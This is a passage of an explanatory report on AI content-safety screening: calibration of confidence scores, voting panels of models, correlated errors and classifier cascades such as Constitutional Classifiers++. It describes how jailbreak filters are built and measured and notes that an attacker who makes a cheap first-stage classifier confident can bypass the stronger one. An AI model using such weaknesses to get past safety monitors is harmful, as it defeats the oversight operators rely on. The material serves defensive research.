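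Models designed for reasoning also had lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate when they reasoned. Chegini and colleagues turned off their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. At that false-positive rate, QwQ-32B had 8.1% recall with reasoning and 31.7% without it. The figures were 16.1% and 39.8% for K2-Think, and 22.3% and 39.9% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning barely changed accuracy for the first two models and slightly lowered it for the third.

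One of Hu's results seems to suggest the opposite. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had an average risk of 0.121 and an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.300 and 0.368 for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version flagged almost everything, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Average risk also covers the whole range of confidence, whereas recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few harmless texts with the highest scores.

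Fine-tuning widened the gap between results with and without reasoning. Compared with the untuned Llama model, it raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 8.2 points without reasoning and lowered it by 15.7 points with reasoning. Instructing a model to be more cautious narrowed the gap. With a prompt to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain, QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one test set. Across the test sets, though, the models still did better without reasoning.

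### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues also tried averaging each model's scores with and without reasoning. Suppose a harmless message and a harmful one both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.40 and 0.80 without it. Their averages are about 0.70 and 0.90, so the operator can set a threshold between them.

The table shows safety-screening results for five general models without safety fine-tuning. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

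| Model | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, averaged | Recall, reasoning | Recall, no reasoning | Recall, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 67.2% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 81.8% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
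| Qwen 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging roughly matched the better mode on both measures but rarely beat it by much. For an operator who cares only about recall at a strict threshold, leaving out the reasoning does about as well as averaging and costs far less. Averaging makes more sense for an operator who needs both good labels at an ordinary threshold and a usable ranking at a strict one.

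The gains were sometimes larger in hallucination detection, where a model checks whether a source document supports an answer. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B had 26.6% recall at a 1% false-positive rate without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped here because the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of correct answers at the default threshold, which left few confident errors to reduce recall at the 1% rate.

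### Token probabilities and stated confidence

An operator can calculate confidence from token probabilities or ask the model to state it. In Hu's tests, stated confidence was better calibrated for all six general models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040 to 0.189, compared with 0.126 to 0.368 for token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues concluded that token probabilities were much better. The two studies appear to disagree because Hu measured ECE, which depends on how closely confidence matches accuracy, while Chegini and colleagues measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which depends only on the order of the scores.

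The studies agree on ranking. Token probabilities gave a lower average risk than stated confidence for all six of Hu's general models. The difference was small for Qwen2.5-7B (0.096 versus 0.102) and larger for OLMo (0.246 versus 0.305).

The gap can be much wider at a strict threshold. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared that confidence with the token probability from the same prompt. The table shows average recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

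| | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| With reasoning | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine test sets. But the two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Chegini and colleagues attribute the lost recall to the coarseness of stated numbers. Suppose a model rates 4% of harmless messages as 95% likely to be harmful and never gives a rating above 95%. A threshold of 95% gives a 4% false-positive rate, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so no threshold gives a 1% rate.

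Small models may hardly vary their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the method of comparison can change which kind of confidence does better, even for the same answers. An operator should therefore compare the kinds of confidence on the measure that matters for its own screen.

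When token probabilities are available, temperature scaling removes most of the reason to use stated confidence. After scaling, the token probabilities had a lower ECE than the unscaled stated confidence for five of Hu's six models, and they still ranked errors better. The exception was OLMo, where the ECE was 0.048 for the scaled token probabilities and 0.040 for stated confidence. But the operators of many hosted models can't get token probabilities, and those taken after reasoning may be a poor measure of how sure the model was. Martin and Roger got better results overall from reasoning followed by a stated score than from a single token without reasoning, though they measured this by AUC, not by recall at a strict threshold.

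### Newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are small or old. The newest model Hu tested was GPT-5.4 mini, which missed 19% of harmful items. OpenAI's interface doesn't show that model's token probabilities, so Hu couldn't calculate an ECE or average risk from them.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) asked 14 frontier models for the probability that a comment was toxic and compared their answers with the majority view of human raters. GPT-5.6 Sol had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, Claude Opus 5 had 0.13 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.17. These figures suggest better calibration than the unscaled token probabilities of Hu's models, but the two studies used different texts and different kinds of confidence. Yadav's calibration figures also rest on only 56 comments, which is too few to rank the models reliably and far too few to measure recall at a 1% false-positive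 rate.

Larger tests outside content moderation suggest that calibration is improving. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ECE fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

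A model that is better calibrated on average may still fail to express doubt when it should. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. With this pattern, choosing cases for review by low confidence would send reviewers the easy cases and miss the hard ones.

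*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) shows how few errors stated confidence can catch. In its question-answering test with buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of 123 answers with at least 90% confidence, and 81% of those were right. Four of the five less confident answers were wrong, but checking all five would have found only 4 of the model's 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more levels of confidence. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more.

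Reasoning can still create false certainty in recent models. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving problems. Solving the problem often improved calibration and ranking. On logic problems, however, Sonnet's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 77% to 70%. The effect Chegini and colleagues found therefore isn't limited to small models or to token probabilities, although this study didn't test safety labels.

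### Low confidence and ambiguous cases

Low confidence mainly suggests that the model may be wrong. It is a poor guide to whether people would disagree, and high confidence doesn't show that they would agree.

High confidence can be justified even when people disagree about a case. If 60% of people find a joke derogatory, a model that predicts the majority label of a large group with 98% confidence may be well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show that 40% disagree. To reflect that disagreement, the score would have to be 60%, the share of people who find the joke derogatory.

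Yadav tested whether scores behave this way on 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of raters who found it toxic. The main test used a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its confidence did not help identify disputed comments. When a comment from the most disputed quarter was paired with one from the rest, the model was less confident about the more disputed comment only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

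The comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" got a score of 0.96, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. Repeated calls gave almost the same scores, so random variation doesn't explain the gap.

Some specialised classifiers did better. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the commercial model was less confident about the more disputed of two comments 56% of the time, and the general model gpt-oss-120b 58% of the time. The figure was 75% for Google's Perspective, a toxicity classifier, and 77% for a version of Detoxify, another classifier. Both were trained on the same collection of comments, which probably helped them learn what its raters disagree about. For a version of Detoxify trained on other data, the figure was 65%.

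A recent general model did only a little better on hate speech. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) used GPT-5.4 Nano's stated confidence to look for the most disputed quarter of 1,000 posts. The model's confidence was lower for a disputed post than for one of the other posts 61% of the time. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of moderation datasets, also found that models' uncertainty didn't fully match disagreement among people, and that smaller models tended to be more confident.

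Asking more specific questions can recover some of the missing information. Yadav had the commercial model answer six further questions in the same call, such as whether a comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. When the model was unsure on several of these questions, people often disagreed about the comment, and this uncertainty picked out the disputed comment 75% of the time. The figure was only 52% with questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted someone, and also 52% when the original six questions were used on hate speech from another platform. The method therefore seems to work only when the questions match what people disagree about, and an operator would have to test that on its own content.

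Ordinary confidence was more useful for avoiding serious mistakes. Yadav assumed that leaving up a toxic comment was five times as bad as removing a harmless one. Under that weighting, sending people the comments on which the model was least confident reduced the total weighted error, while choosing comments by the model's uncertainty on the six questions did no better than chance. The best threshold for removing a comment is a probability of toxicity of 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%, so the riskiest decisions are those near 17%. A comment that splits people evenly is well above that threshold.

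This result was partly luck, because the model's scores were so inflated that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of raters, which is close to 17%. If errors were weighted differently or the scores were recalibrated, the comments nearest to 0.5 might not be the riskiest.

Reasoning may make ambiguity harder to detect. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) included questions that had no determinate answer. Models labelled these questions as indeterminate 77% of the time when they answered directly, but only 62% to 67% of the time when told to reason first. Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on questions that did have an answer. This fits what Chegini and colleagues found, since a model that has reasoned its way to one answer may be less likely to report that the question is open.

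Hu's results don't settle whether confidence picks out errors on ambiguous cases, because most of the items were fairly clear. One test set, for example, included statements that people had rated 1, 2, 4 or 5 for toxicity but excluded those rated 3. The finding that the least confident half contained 71% of the errors therefore applies mostly to hard cases, where a better model could get the label right. When people disagree about the label, even a good confidence ranking can't bring the error rate below the limit set by that disagreement.

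An operator can find out what low confidence means in its own traffic by having several people label a sample of low-confidence messages under its policy. If they agree, the cases are hard for the model but not ambiguous, and if they disagree, the cases are ambiguous. The operator should also have them label a sample of high-confidence messages, since only that will show how many disputed cases the model decides with high confidence.

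## Whether repeated calls and panels of models help

An operator that doesn't trust a single call can make several and take the majority answer. The extra calls can repeat the same prompt, reword it, use a different model, or ask the first model to reconsider. In theory, voting is very effective when the calls make different mistakes and each is more likely to be right than wrong on the case at hand, but ambiguous cases often meet neither condition.

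### Three independent calls

Suppose three calls each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one call on a message doesn't make a mistake by the others more likely. If r is the recall of one call, the chance that at least two of the three flag a harmful message is

r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

The same formula with 0.05 in place of r gives a false-positive rate of 0.7%. The table compares the possible voting rules, with precision calculated for traffic in which 10% of messages are harmful.

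| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Flag on any vote | 99.2% | 14.3% | 44% |
| Flag on a majority | 89.6% | 0.7% | 93% |
| Flag only if unanimous | 51.2% | 0.01% | 99.8% |

Flagging a case when any call flags it, or only when every call does, reduces one kind of error but increases the other, much as moving the threshold does. A majority vote reduces both. With nine independent calls, it would reach 98% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.003%. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785, and it is the usual argument for panels of models.

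### Errors that repeat

If the three calls always make the same mistakes, voting leaves recall at 80% and the false-positive rate at 5% but triples the cost.

Real calls fall somewhere in between. As a simple model, suppose the three calls copy one another on a share c of messages and err independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then c, and

panel's rate = c × single-call rate + (1 − c) × independent-panel rate

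When c is 0.4, a majority vote has 85.8% recall and a 2.4% false-positive rate. This is still better than one call, but the false-positive rate is more than three times what it would be if the votes were independent.

The loss is much greater when harm is rare. In the earlier chatbot example, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a single call has a precision of 0.9%. A majority vote of three independent calls would raise it to about 25%, because independent false alarms rarely coincide. With c at 0.4, the vote's precision is only 2.2%.

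Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were both wrong on legal questions gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

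These percentages don't carry over directly to a screen with two labels, because two models that are both wrong about a message always give it the same wrong label. The relevant comparison there depends on whether the models are wrong about the same messages.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of texts, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample had equal shares of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among them. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the size of the panel:

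effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more similar models could never raise the number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The methods Kohli tried for giving more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

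Some of that gap may come from the reference labels. If people split 55 to 45 on a pair and all nine models choose the minority reading, all nine are marked wrong, though their reading may be reasonable. The best judge is also known only in hindsight. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. An operator that can test models on its own labelled traffic will usually do as well with the best one as with a panel. If it can't run that test, a panel gives it some protection against choosing a poor model.

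*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting events. By the formula above, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research that used different questions.

### Cases that most calls get wrong

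Voting amplifies whichever answer a call is more likely to give. If each call is right 60% of the time on a case, a majority of three is right 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Overall recall can be good even when there are such cases. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful messages are clear and 20 are ambiguous, and a call catches each clear message with a probability of 90% and each ambiguous one with a probability of 40%. Its overall recall is 80%. The table shows the effect of majority voting, assuming repeated calls on the same message err independently.

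| Calls | Clear messages caught (of 80) | Ambiguous messages caught (of 20) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 8.0 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 77.8 | 7.0 | 84.8% |
| 9 | 79.9 | 5.3 | 85.3% |
| Very many | 80.0 | 0.0 | 80.0% |

Voting across three calls raises overall recall, but the screen catches fewer of the ambiguous messages, and with enough calls it would miss all of them. Voting would therefore look like a success in a test that reported only overall recall.

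Models can be wrong far more often than this on ambiguous cases. GPT-5 recognised only 7.8% of the uncertain cases in PSEBench. If it had a 7.8% chance of recognising each case, a majority vote of three calls would recognise 1.7%. In Nakamura and colleagues' study of political texts, models agreed with the human majority on about two-thirds of the disputed texts, so voting is more likely to help there. It might still help little, because that average could combine texts that the models nearly always get right with others that they nearly always get wrong.

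When the policy is vague, more votes don't supply the missing rule. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues studied how models choose papers for literature reviews. One review was limited to research carried out in the software industry. A model didn't count Volvo Trucks as part of that industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. Polling more models would show how models usually read "software industry", but not what the researcher meant by it. A sentence defining the term in the instructions would settle this without extra calls.

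### Rerunning the same prompt

Rerunning the same prompt is the easiest way to get more votes, but often the least informative. A model normally picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. If "yes" has a probability of 0.80, about 20 of 25 runs will return "yes". The share of "yes" votes is a rough estimate of that probability, which a single call could have returned directly. If the operator sets the model to pick the most likely token every time, the runs will be nearly identical.

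Rerunning the model makes more sense when token probabilities aren't available, or when the model reasons before it answers, because its reasoning may differ between runs. But voting can correct few errors if the model seldom changes its answer between identical runs, as was the case with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the tests by Weng and colleagues.

Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, built a filter that evaluates each prompt several times. A model reasons about whether the prompt is dangerous or tries to trick the chatbot, then answers yes or no. The filter runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times or a small Llama model 25 times. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one, and the filter blocks the prompt if the total is positive. With five calls, two "yes" answers are enough to block. If the calls were independent and each had 80% recall and a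 5% false-positive rate, this rule would give 99.3% recall and a 2.3% false-positive rate. It favours recall more than a simple majority does.

The filter blocked at least 99.5% of harmful prompts that the researchers had randomly altered to get past safeguards. Of 250 ordinary prompts, it blocked none with Claude and one with Llama, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. With so few prompts, the true rates could be as high as 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama. At 1.5%, a service would block 15,000 of every million harmless requests. The paper describes the 250 prompts as normal and non-dangerous, so the test didn't measure how often the filter blocks borderline requests, where false positives are most likely.

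For Llama, the benefit of repetition levelled off at about 12 runs. The filter's misses show why more runs can stop helping. In one set of 1,000 altered prompts, the Claude version let five through. Four had received one "yes" in five runs, so blocking on a single "yes" would have caught them. The fifth received "no" every time, so no way of counting those votes would have caught it.

Armstrong and colleagues also had Llama judge the chatbot's replies instead of the prompts. This filter was weaker, blocking only 760 of 1,000 replies to prompts that had got past the chatbot's safeguards. But it blocked the replies to all three prompts in that set that either version of the prompt filter had missed. Three cases are too few to measure the benefit, but they suggest that a second check can catch what the first misses by examining different text, even if it is less accurate overall.

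### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the policy can reveal that an answer is unstable even when identical runs agree. Averaging over several wordings should also reduce errors that depend on one phrase, but the majority can still be wrong. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, judged the republished health article described earlier correctly under the original policy but incorrectly under two rewordings, so a majority vote across the three would have been wrong.

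An operator can also use rewording to make a screen stricter, by requiring every version of a request to look harmless. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for chatbots connected to chemistry tools. A small fine-tuned model classifies each request twice, once in plain wording and once in an academic framing, and the system allows the request if both versions look like requests for information or safety advice. This is equivalent to flagging on any vote, so it favours recall.

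If one version looks like a request for restricted help, the system checks the compound against official records and predictions of its properties before deciding whether to block the request. It blocks the request if it finds a match, and sends it to review if the evidence is incomplete or the two versions disagree. If both versions look like restricted requests, but the evidence is complete and nothing flags the compound, the system allows the request.

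The test included 4,920 requests that mixed restricted actions with ordinary ones. The classifier wrongly called 16 of them harmless in the plain version and one in the academic version, but none in both. The chance of a double error can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates, however closely the errors are correlated:

P(both wrong) ≤ min(P(plain wrong), P(academic wrong))

In this test, the limit is 1 in 4,920. The academic version had only one error, so at most one error could have overlapped, and the result doesn't show that the errors are independent. The requests came from ten templates, each filled in with 492 compounds, so they test only a narrow range of the ways people might phrase a request.

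Under the stricter rule, the system blocked or held for review only 269 of 15,744 harmless requests (1.7%). All 269 came from two templates that used words associated with restricted activities, one about filling in approval forms and the other about editing text. Both templates are hard cases that the system might handle correctly with better training.

Checking the compound provides facts that repeated votes on a request's wording cannot. The system blocked 93.9% of restricted requests about compounds in the high-risk group and held the rest for review, but it allowed 74.9% of the same kinds of request about comparison compounds. Other screens could similarly use evidence from outside the text, such as an account's history or a reading of the chatbot's internal activity.

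### Changing the model

Different models should make less similar mistakes than repeated calls to one model. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on replies from five chatbots to 5,000 prompts. Three small models judged whether each reply was harmful, and the majority decided. The researchers compared all 20 possible trios from a pool of six models with three calls to the same Llama model. The table gives the median for the mixed trios.

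| Chatbot judged | Recall, identical → mixed | False-positive rate, identical → mixed | Precision, identical → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 49.6% → 43.6% | 5.4% → 3.5% | 43.6% → 52.5% |
| GLM-4-32B | 51.4% → 41.4% | 6.4% → 4.7% | 23.6% → 28.7% |
| phi-4 | 30.6% → 21.6% | 3.2% → 2.9% | 8.9% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% → 49.5% | 4.8% → 10.8% | 32.8% → 23.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% → 68.2% | 4.8% → 12.9% | 34.0% → 27.0% |

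The mixed trios did not have both higher recall and a lower false-positive rate in any row. They flagged fewer replies from the two GLM chatbots and phi-4, and more from the two Qwen chatbots. On the GLM replies, precision rose but recall fell. An operator can often get a similar trade-off from a single call by changing its threshold.

The mixed trios also differ from the Llama panel in more than diversity, because they include models that may be better or worse judges than Llama. A fairer test would compare them with panels of three calls to the same model, for each of the six models. The main results don't show how well a single call to Llama would have done, which an operator needs to know before paying for three. On Qwen3-14B's replies, a single call to the dedicated classifier Llama Guard 3 had 36.0% recall and a 4.7% false-positive rate, about as good as three calls to the general Llama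 model.

The reference labels came from a much larger Qwen model. A second model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled replies, but the larger model had labelled only nine of those harmful. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that when one model marks another's answers, it counts the mistakes they share as correct. This could make some of the trios look better than they are and others look worse.

Disagreement between models doesn't guarantee useful independence either. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used a committee of three models to label 275,966 chatbot responses while testing a way to make models safer. The judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of the responses, whereas three people choosing between two labels by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. Pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 54% of items. Together, these rates imply that all three judges gave different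 answers on about 6% of items, leaving no majority. Those ties were broken by a fixed order of priority based on the judges' size.

The choice of judge could change the study's conclusion, because some judges used alone reversed the sign of the estimated change in safety for the smaller models on the same responses. Han and Takahashi prefer majority labels for that reason, but they had no human labels to show that the majority was right. They also give examples where it looks wrong, such as replies that open with a refusal but are labelled as if the harmful request had succeeded. Models can disagree because they apply different standards, as the seven safety judges compared by Jeon and colleagues did, and in that case a majority vote isn't necessarily closer to the operator's policy than a single model's label.

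One unsuitable model can ruin the precision of a panel that flags an item on any single vote. In the industry review that Mäntylä and colleagues studied, a person chose 33 of 445 papers. Accepting every paper chosen by either of two models would have let in 228, of which at most 14% could have matched the person's choices. This was mostly because Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as a study carried out in industry. Requiring three models to agree cut the number to 43, of which the person had chosen 30, giving 70% precision and 91% recall. The researchers adopted this rule after seeing Gemini's results and added the third model at the same time, so the improvement partly reflects hindsight.

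### Asking the model to reconsider

Asking a model to reconsider differs from taking a vote because the second answer can depend on the first. The model might notice an oversight, but it could also defend its earlier answer or abandon a correct one. Suppose a model reconsiders 100 uncertain labels, 70 of which are right. If it changes 20% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones, it corrects 12 errors and introduces 14.

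Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, tested whether a second prompt improved GPT-5.4 mini's screening of eight sets of medical abstracts. If the model reported low or medium confidence, or used words such as "unclear" or "borderline", the second prompt reminded it of its stated confidence, gave it a separate classifier's output and asked it to reconsider. They report that this happened for 22.2% of abstracts and changed no decisions. They conclude that models of this kind can't usefully review their own uncertain answers.

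The paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that the second pass changed no decisions. If none changed, accuracy should have been almost the same as with a single call, yet precision on one set of abstracts was 14.3% with the second pass and 12.0% without it. A second call on a fifth of the papers should also have used noticeably more tokens, but the average was 323 per paper, against 324 for one call. The experiment stored each response under its paper, condition, classifier decision and model, but not its pass, so some second calls may have retrieved the first answer. Whatever their cause, these discrepancies make the finding weak evidence that reconsidering never helps.

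Giving the model the classifier's output in the first prompt raised F1 slightly, by 0.011, and used 28% more tokens. If extra information is available, including it from the start avoids having the model answer without it first.

### Using the split instead of the majority

The number of judges who agree can indicate how reliable a label is, even when the majority label itself isn't useful. In Kohli's test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63% of the time, so the split items contained about 90% of the panel's errors. But 29 of the unanimous labels were wrong, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

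Chen and colleagues found that replies with more votes to flag them were more likely to be harmful, with the sharpest rise between one vote and two. They suggest logging replies with one vote, reviewing those with two and applying the strictest response to those with three. Replies with fewer than two votes still need some checking, because they included all the harmful replies that the trios missed. In the main results, the median mixed trio missed between 32% and 78% of harmful replies, depending on the chatbot.

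Vote counts can also replace a score that the model's provider doesn't supply. Three votes give only four levels, which is too coarse for a strict false-positive rate. Twenty-five runs give 26 levels, but the count still varies by chance. If a model answers "yes" half the time on a message, the share of "yes" answers in 25 runs will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Averaging the scores from several models keeps more information than counting their labels. So does averaging scores with and without reasoning, which Chegini and colleagues tried with modest gains.

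When votes split, what differed between the calls can help the operator find the cause. If identical runs disagree, the case is probably close to the model's dividing line. If the answer changes when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning, the problem is at least partly the model's sensitivity to phrasing. If different models give stable but opposite answers, they may be applying different interpretations of the policy, and the operator should check whether people also interpret it differently.

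## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person

An operator can let a single call settle the easy cases and pass the rest to a stronger model or a human reviewer. This saves money and reduces false alarms, and both Anthropic and OpenAI screen their chatbots this way. It helps less with ambiguous cases. A stronger model or a person can often correct a mistake on a hard case, but if the text leaves out a decisive fact, they need a way to find it.

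### When escalation pays

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 when a machine should decline to decide. It should do so when even the better of its available decisions has a higher expected cost than declining. In a safety screen, if p is the probability that a message is harmful and C_R is the cost of a review, the operator should escalate when

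min((1 − p) × C_FP, p × C_FN) > C_R

where C_FP and C_FN are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 99 and a review costs 0.1:

| Chance of harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of flagging | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 1.00 | Allow |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | Review |
| 50% | 49.5 | 0.50 | Review |
| 95% | 94.1 | 0.05 | Flag |

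Review has the lowest expected cost when the probability is between about 0.1% and 90%. This range shrinks as the cost of a review rises, and it disappears when that cost reaches 0.99, because the expected cost of the better automatic decision is never higher than that.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses one harmful message in ten, a review has an expected loss of 0.1 + 9.9p, which is the lowest of the options only when p is between about 0.11% and 8.3%. Above that range, it is better to flag the message without a review, because the reviewer might release something dangerous. For the worst harms, a fallible reviewer is therefore most useful for messages that are probably harmless.

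The rule also needs a realistic value for p, which a call's confidence often fails to provide.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and a costlier one reads only what the cheap one flags. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Of the requests it passes on, the second stage flags 92% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. For a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the results are:

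| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 98 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by both stages | 90 | 500 |

To get the rates for the whole cascade, multiply the rates of the two stages:

recall = 0.98 × 0.92 = 90%

false-positive rate = 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05%

If the first stage costs 1 unit per request, the second costs 3, and 10% of requests reach the second, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3 units per request. Running the second stage on every request would cost 3 units per request.

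The cascade also makes human review practical. At two minutes per item, people would need about 3,300 hours to check everything the first stage flagged, but only 20 hours to check what both stages flagged.

The second stage's error rates have to be measured on the requests it receives. The harmless requests that reach it are those that look most like harmful ones, so it will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. Suppose the second-stage classifier would wrongly flag 0.1% of all harmless requests if it read everything. If the first stage escalates 10% of harmless requests, including all the ones the second stage would wrongly flag, the second stage will wrongly flag 1% of the harmless requests it receives. The cascade's false-positive rate will then be 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, which is the same as running the second stage on everything. In this case the cascade saves money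 but doesn't reduce false positives.

A cascade reduces false alarms when its stages make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. They think this happened because the weak classifier screened out more false positives than true positives. Their best cascades for detecting requests about biological weapons used less than a tenth of the strong classifier's compute, with little loss of performance. Asking a model to recheck its own answer helps less, and GPT-5.4 mini reportedly changed no decisions when asked to reconsider.

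The second stage can't catch harmful requests that the first stage lets through, because it never receives them. In the example, even a perfect second stage couldn't raise recall above 98%. Ambiguous requests probably make up a large share of the misses. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful requests are ambiguous, and the first stage flags 92% of those and 99.5% of the clear ones. Its recall is still 98%, but ambiguous requests account for four-fifths of the misses.

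Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can make the weak model confident that a prompt is safe never has to get past the strong one. They hadn't tested their cascades against such attacks. They also suggest letting the first stage sort inputs into harmless, harmful and unsure, and escalating only the unsure ones. That would save more money, but then the strong model wouldn't check the inputs that the first stage confidently labels harmful either.

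### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from a cascade in use. Its original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one model to screen prompts and another to screen replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%.

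Separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with one classifier that reads the prompt, then checks the reply in the context of the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the chatbot writes it. This made the system harder to get past but used 50% more compute than the original, because a larger model had to read the replies.

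To cut the cost, they put a model about a third as expensive in front of the exchange classifier. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, so the first stage accounted for roughly 77% of the total cost, the same proportion as in the invented example above. The new system cut costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software together accounted for a factor of 3, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

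The final version replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which uses the activations, large sets of numbers that a chatbot computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Since the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

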